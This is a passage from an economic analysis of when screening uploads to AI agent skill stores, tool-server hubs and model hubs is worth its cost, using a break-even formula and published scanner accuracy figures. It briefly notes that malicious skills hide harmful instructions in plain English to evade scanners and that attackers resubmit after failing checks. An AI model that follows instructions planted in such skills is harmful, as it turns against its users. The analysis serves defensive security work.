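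The reviews then cost $100,000, the delay $498,500, and the 997 wrongly blocked skills $199,400, for a total of about $798,000. The check catches 240 harmful skills, so each one costs about $3,300 to catch. Screening pays if the average harmful skill would have done more than about $3,300 of harm.

The same reasoning for a single upload gives the break-even harm per harmful component:

[c + (1 − b)·(f·L + w)] / [b·(1 − r)·d]

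The top line is the average cost of screening an upload. The hub always pays c for the review. If the upload is harmless, which has probability 1 − b, screening also adds a delay cost w and a chance f of blocking the upload and losing L. The bottom line is the chance that screening prevents harm. The upload must be harmful (b) and the check must catch it (d). Liability already prevents a share r of the harm, leaving 1 − r for screening to prevent.

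All three cases below assume L = $200, c = $1 and w = $5.

| Input | Skill from an anonymous publisher | Tool server from an established firm | Model open to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, b | 0.3% (ClawHub's verdicts) | 0.01% (assumption) | 1% (assumption) |
| Share of harmful components caught, d | 80% (assumption) | 80% (assumption) | 20% (assumption) |
| False positive rate, f | 1% (assumption) | 1% (assumption) | 5% (assumption) |
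| Share of harm liability prevents, r | 0 (assumption) | 90% (assumption) | 0 (assumption) |
| Break-even harm | about $3,300 | about $1 million | about $7,900 |

### A skill from an anonymous publisher

Nobody has measured the average harm a malicious skill does, but download counts help to judge whether $3,300 is a lot. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the median skill on ClawHub had 515 downloads in June. Screening would break even if a harmful skill with that many downloads cost its victims about $6.50 per download. Assuming one download in 50 led to a $500 theft, the skill would do $5,150 of harm and screening would be worth its cost.

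The margin is thin. Starting from $5,150 and changing one input at a time, the answer reverses if:

- fewer than 0.19% of uploads are harmful;
- the check catches less than 52% of them;
- it blocks more than 3.2% of harmless skills;
- a review costs more than about $5.40, or the delay more than about $9.40;
- a wrongly blocked skill costs more than about $640;
- liability already prevents more than 35% of the harm.

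Having a person examine every skill would fail this test at the $14 per submission estimated earlier for Apple. Blocking every skill that ClawHub labels suspicious would fail by more, because it would raise f to about 38% and the break-even harm to about $34,000. Even if this caught every harmful skill, the break-even harm would still be about $27,000.

The base rate matters most because published figures for it differ so much. Koi counted 12% of ClawHub's skills as malicious in February 2026, which gives a break-even harm of $75. Firmis Labs verified 14 pieces of active malware among 40,059 skills, which gives a break-even harm of about $29,000.

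### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the hub uses a more aggressive check that catches 90% of harmful skills and flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 skills, it flags 270 of the 300 harmful ones and 4,985 of the 99,700 harmless ones. Only 270 of the 5,255 flags, about one in twenty, are correct. The check wrongly flags only a small share of harmless skills, but there are more than 300 harmless skills for each harmful one.

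The same effect appears in live data. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a trial on about 91,800 new PyPI releases, of which 216 were malicious. At a setting that allowed about 1% false positives, the detector caught 180 of them and raised 781 false alarms, so 19% of its alerts were correct. At a stricter setting, 53% of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 92 of the malicious releases.

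A check can be worth its cost even when few of its flags are correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about detectors for fraudulent calls, where the acceptable share of correct flags depends on what an intervention costs and what it prevents. By the formula, the check whose flags are correct one time in twenty is worth its cost if a harmful skill causes more than about $5,900 in damage.

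The PyPI trial also shows how far to loosen a check. Moving from the strict setting to the 1% setting caught 88 more malicious packages but raised 700 more false alarms. If each false alarm blocks a package and costs $200, each extra catch costs about $1,600. Loosening the check further, to 10% false positives, caught only 16 more packages and raised 8,371 more false alarms, or about $105,000 per extra catch.

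Repository administrators want far fewer false alarms than this calculation allows. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) reports that administrators would accept a false positive rate of at most 0.001% for scans after release, and even less for scans that block. They had about 20 minutes a week for this work. That limit makes sense for volunteers who must read each alert and do not bear the losses from missed malware, but it would let through many packages worth catching.

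Some detectors come closer to what they want. *MalGuard* (2025) describes one that flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages. Reviewers confirmed 113 of those as malicious, and most of the 31 false alarms were harmless test packages. Nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed, so its d is unknown.

### What skill scanners achieve

The assumed d of 80% and f of 1% are close to the PyPI detector's results on ordinary code. Scanners for agent skills have done worse in published tests.

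*MalSkillBench* (2026) has the largest test, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones from ClawHub. Most of the malicious skills were generated to cover many kinds of attack, and 703 were real. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, along with a new system that also runs each skill in isolation and records what it tries to do. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple text classifiers on some collections of skills and tested them on others.

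The table puts their results into the formula, keeping the skill case's other inputs.

| Scanner | Test | d | f | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench*, real attacks | 88% | 0.1% | $2,300 |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench*, all attacks | 22% | 0.1% | $9,500 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | *MalSkillBench*, real attacks | 77% | 2% | $4,300 |
| Sentry, with language model | *MalSkillBench*, all attacks | 98% | 23% | $17,900 |
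| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | Their test | 85% | 8% | $8,900 |
| Cisco, default settings | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | $42,200 |
| Best text classifier | Wang and colleagues, unseen sources | 96% | 62% | $45,500 |
| Cisco, local settings | Wang and colleagues, unseen sources | 2.5% | 1.1% | $109,000 |

If a harmful skill does $5,150 of harm, only VirusTotal and Snyk pay for themselves, and only against the real attacks. Most of those attacks told the user to install a fake prerequisite, which antivirus engines often recognise. An attacker who hid harmful instructions in plain English instead would get past VirusTotal more often. VirusTotal's measured false positive rate is also too low, because the 4,000 harmless skills used to measure it had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

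Concerns short of malware are even harder to catch. In Xiong and Zhang's study, two reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting, the three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought a person should examine. The sample came from a small group of skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may differ across the whole store.

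A scanner that flags too many skills can still be worth using if a person reviews the ones it flags. Suppose Sentry's scanner examines every skill, each review of a flagged skill costs $14, and the reviewer clears 95% of the false alarms without approving anything harmful. The break-even harm then falls from $17,900 to about $3,900. In ClawHub's busiest month, when publishers created at least 26,000 skills, this would have taken about seven full-time reviewers spending 12 minutes on each flagged skill. Reviewing new versions of existing skills would add to their work.

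Repeat attempts lower d. If a check catches 80% of malicious skills, and a publisher whose skill fails it tries up to twice more with independent results, the check stops him only 51% of the time, and the break-even harm rises to about $5,200. d is higher when publishers carelessly upload many malicious skills from one account. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. If a thief uploads 50 skills from one account, a check that catches only a fifth of them will almost certainly catch at least one, and the hub can then remove the rest.

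### A tool server from an established firm

For a tool server from a known company, the break-even harm is about $1 million. The low base rate accounts for most of the difference from the skill's figure. Without liability, the break-even harm would still be about $100,000, so liability raises it tenfold.

The assumed r of 90% is much higher than the 27% of the harm that such a company might expect to pay for, by the previous section's rough estimate. But a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm may still prevent most of it if cheap precautions are very effective. In Shavell's example, a company expecting to pay 27% of a $100,000 loss would prevent more than 99.9% of accidents, though his formula exaggerates the effect.

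If a faulty release would do $100,000 of harm, better scanning would not make screening worthwhile. Even if a check caused no delay and never blocked a harmless server, a faulty release would have to do $125,000 of harm for the check to cover its $1 review. Current scanners fall far short of this. *MalTool* (2026) found that two scanners built for agent tools typically flagged 30% to more than 50% of harmless ones, which would raise the break-even harm to between about $8 million and $13 million. VirusTotal missed nearly all the malicious tools in the same tests.

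The answer does reverse if the base rate is ten times as high, which might be true of companies that have published bad releases before. It also reverses if the loss is much larger. Thieves took about $8.5 million through Trust Wallet's browser extension, and a single release of that kind would justify screening at these rates. Liability also prevents less when thieves steal a firm's publishing key, although the prospect of repaying customers gives the firm a reason to guard the key.

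The hub can check a local tool server before release but cannot see later changes to a remote one, so d is probably well below 80% for remote servers.

### A model open to misuse

For a model that some users will misuse, the break-even harm is about $7,900. It rises to about $32,000 if d is 5% and falls to about $3,200 if d is 50%. If we assume each misused model does $10,000 of harm, screening is worth its cost when d is above 16%.

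Nobody has measured d well for misuse, partly because it depends on what people do after a hub refuses them. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the models that would be misused, but three quarters of the would-be misusers find or make a substitute. The check then prevents only 20% of the harm, and even perfect reviewers would prevent only 25%. The check could prevent more harm from an original model that nobody has copied yet, because refusing to release it leaves users without a copy to use instead.

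The $200 loss from blocking a harmless component is also less plausible for a model than for a skill. If a harmless model would have been the basis for many other products, and blocking it costs its publisher and users $10,000, the break-even harm rises to about $250,000. This is another reason to limit such screening to a recognisable class, such as imitations of real people.

### Fast removal and waiting periods

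Screening can prevent only the harm that would otherwise happen before removal. Suppose the skill that does $5,150 of harm does it evenly over a year, or about $14 a day. If the hub would remove it within a month, screening could prevent only about $420 of harm, far below the $3,300 needed to break even. If removal took 282 days, the median for malicious Chrome extensions, screening could prevent about $4,000 and would be worth its cost. Screening breaks even if removal takes about 236 days.

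Fast removal helps less with popular components, because a malicious version can do great damage in hours. ReversingLabs quotes an engineer who says that malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, were live for three hours. He or she says a 12-hour waiting period would have prevented most of the damage.

A seven-day wait would have blocked eight of the ten attacks in Woodruff's tally. If such a wait also prevented 80% of the harm from the skill, about $1,000 of harm would be left. Screening would then no longer be worth its cost, even with the cost of the delay assigned to the waiting period, because screening without that cost breaks even at about $1,250 of harm.

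This calculation assumes someone examines the skill during the wait, which may not happen for an obscure one. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that waiting does nothing about code that is insecure by mistake, so it offers little protection against honest errors by established firms.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the base rate as fixed, although screening may change it. ClawHub's 0.3% comes from a store that already scanned uploads. If the store stopped scanning, thieves who had given up might return, and the base rate to use would be closer to February's 12%. The break-even harm would then be closer to $75 than to $3,300. A hub that dropped its checks because they found few malicious uploads could be making a costly mistake.

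Average harm can also depend on rare disasters that a study may miss. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful models do $100 of harm and the other does $1 million. The average, about $10,100, is enough to justify screening in the model case. But a researcher who studied 50 harmful models would have about a 60% chance of seeing only the small losses, and would then conclude that screening was a waste. If the worst outcome is irreversible, such as the release of weights that help someone build a weapon, no later payment or correction can make up for a wrong estimate. A dollar average is then a poor guide, even if someone could calculate it.

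Finally, the formula adds up costs to everyone, but a hub decides based on its own costs. A free hub pays for reviews but loses little when it delays or blocks a harmless skill. If it also expects to pay 1% of the harm, the rough figure given earlier for an American hub, a $1 review is worthwhile for the hub only when a harmful skill does more than about $42,000 of harm. If the review costs a cent, as the automated check run by Holzbauer and colleagues did, the threshold falls to about $420. Such a hub would use too few human reviewers and run cheap scans even where delays and wrongly blocked skills cost others more than the scans saved.
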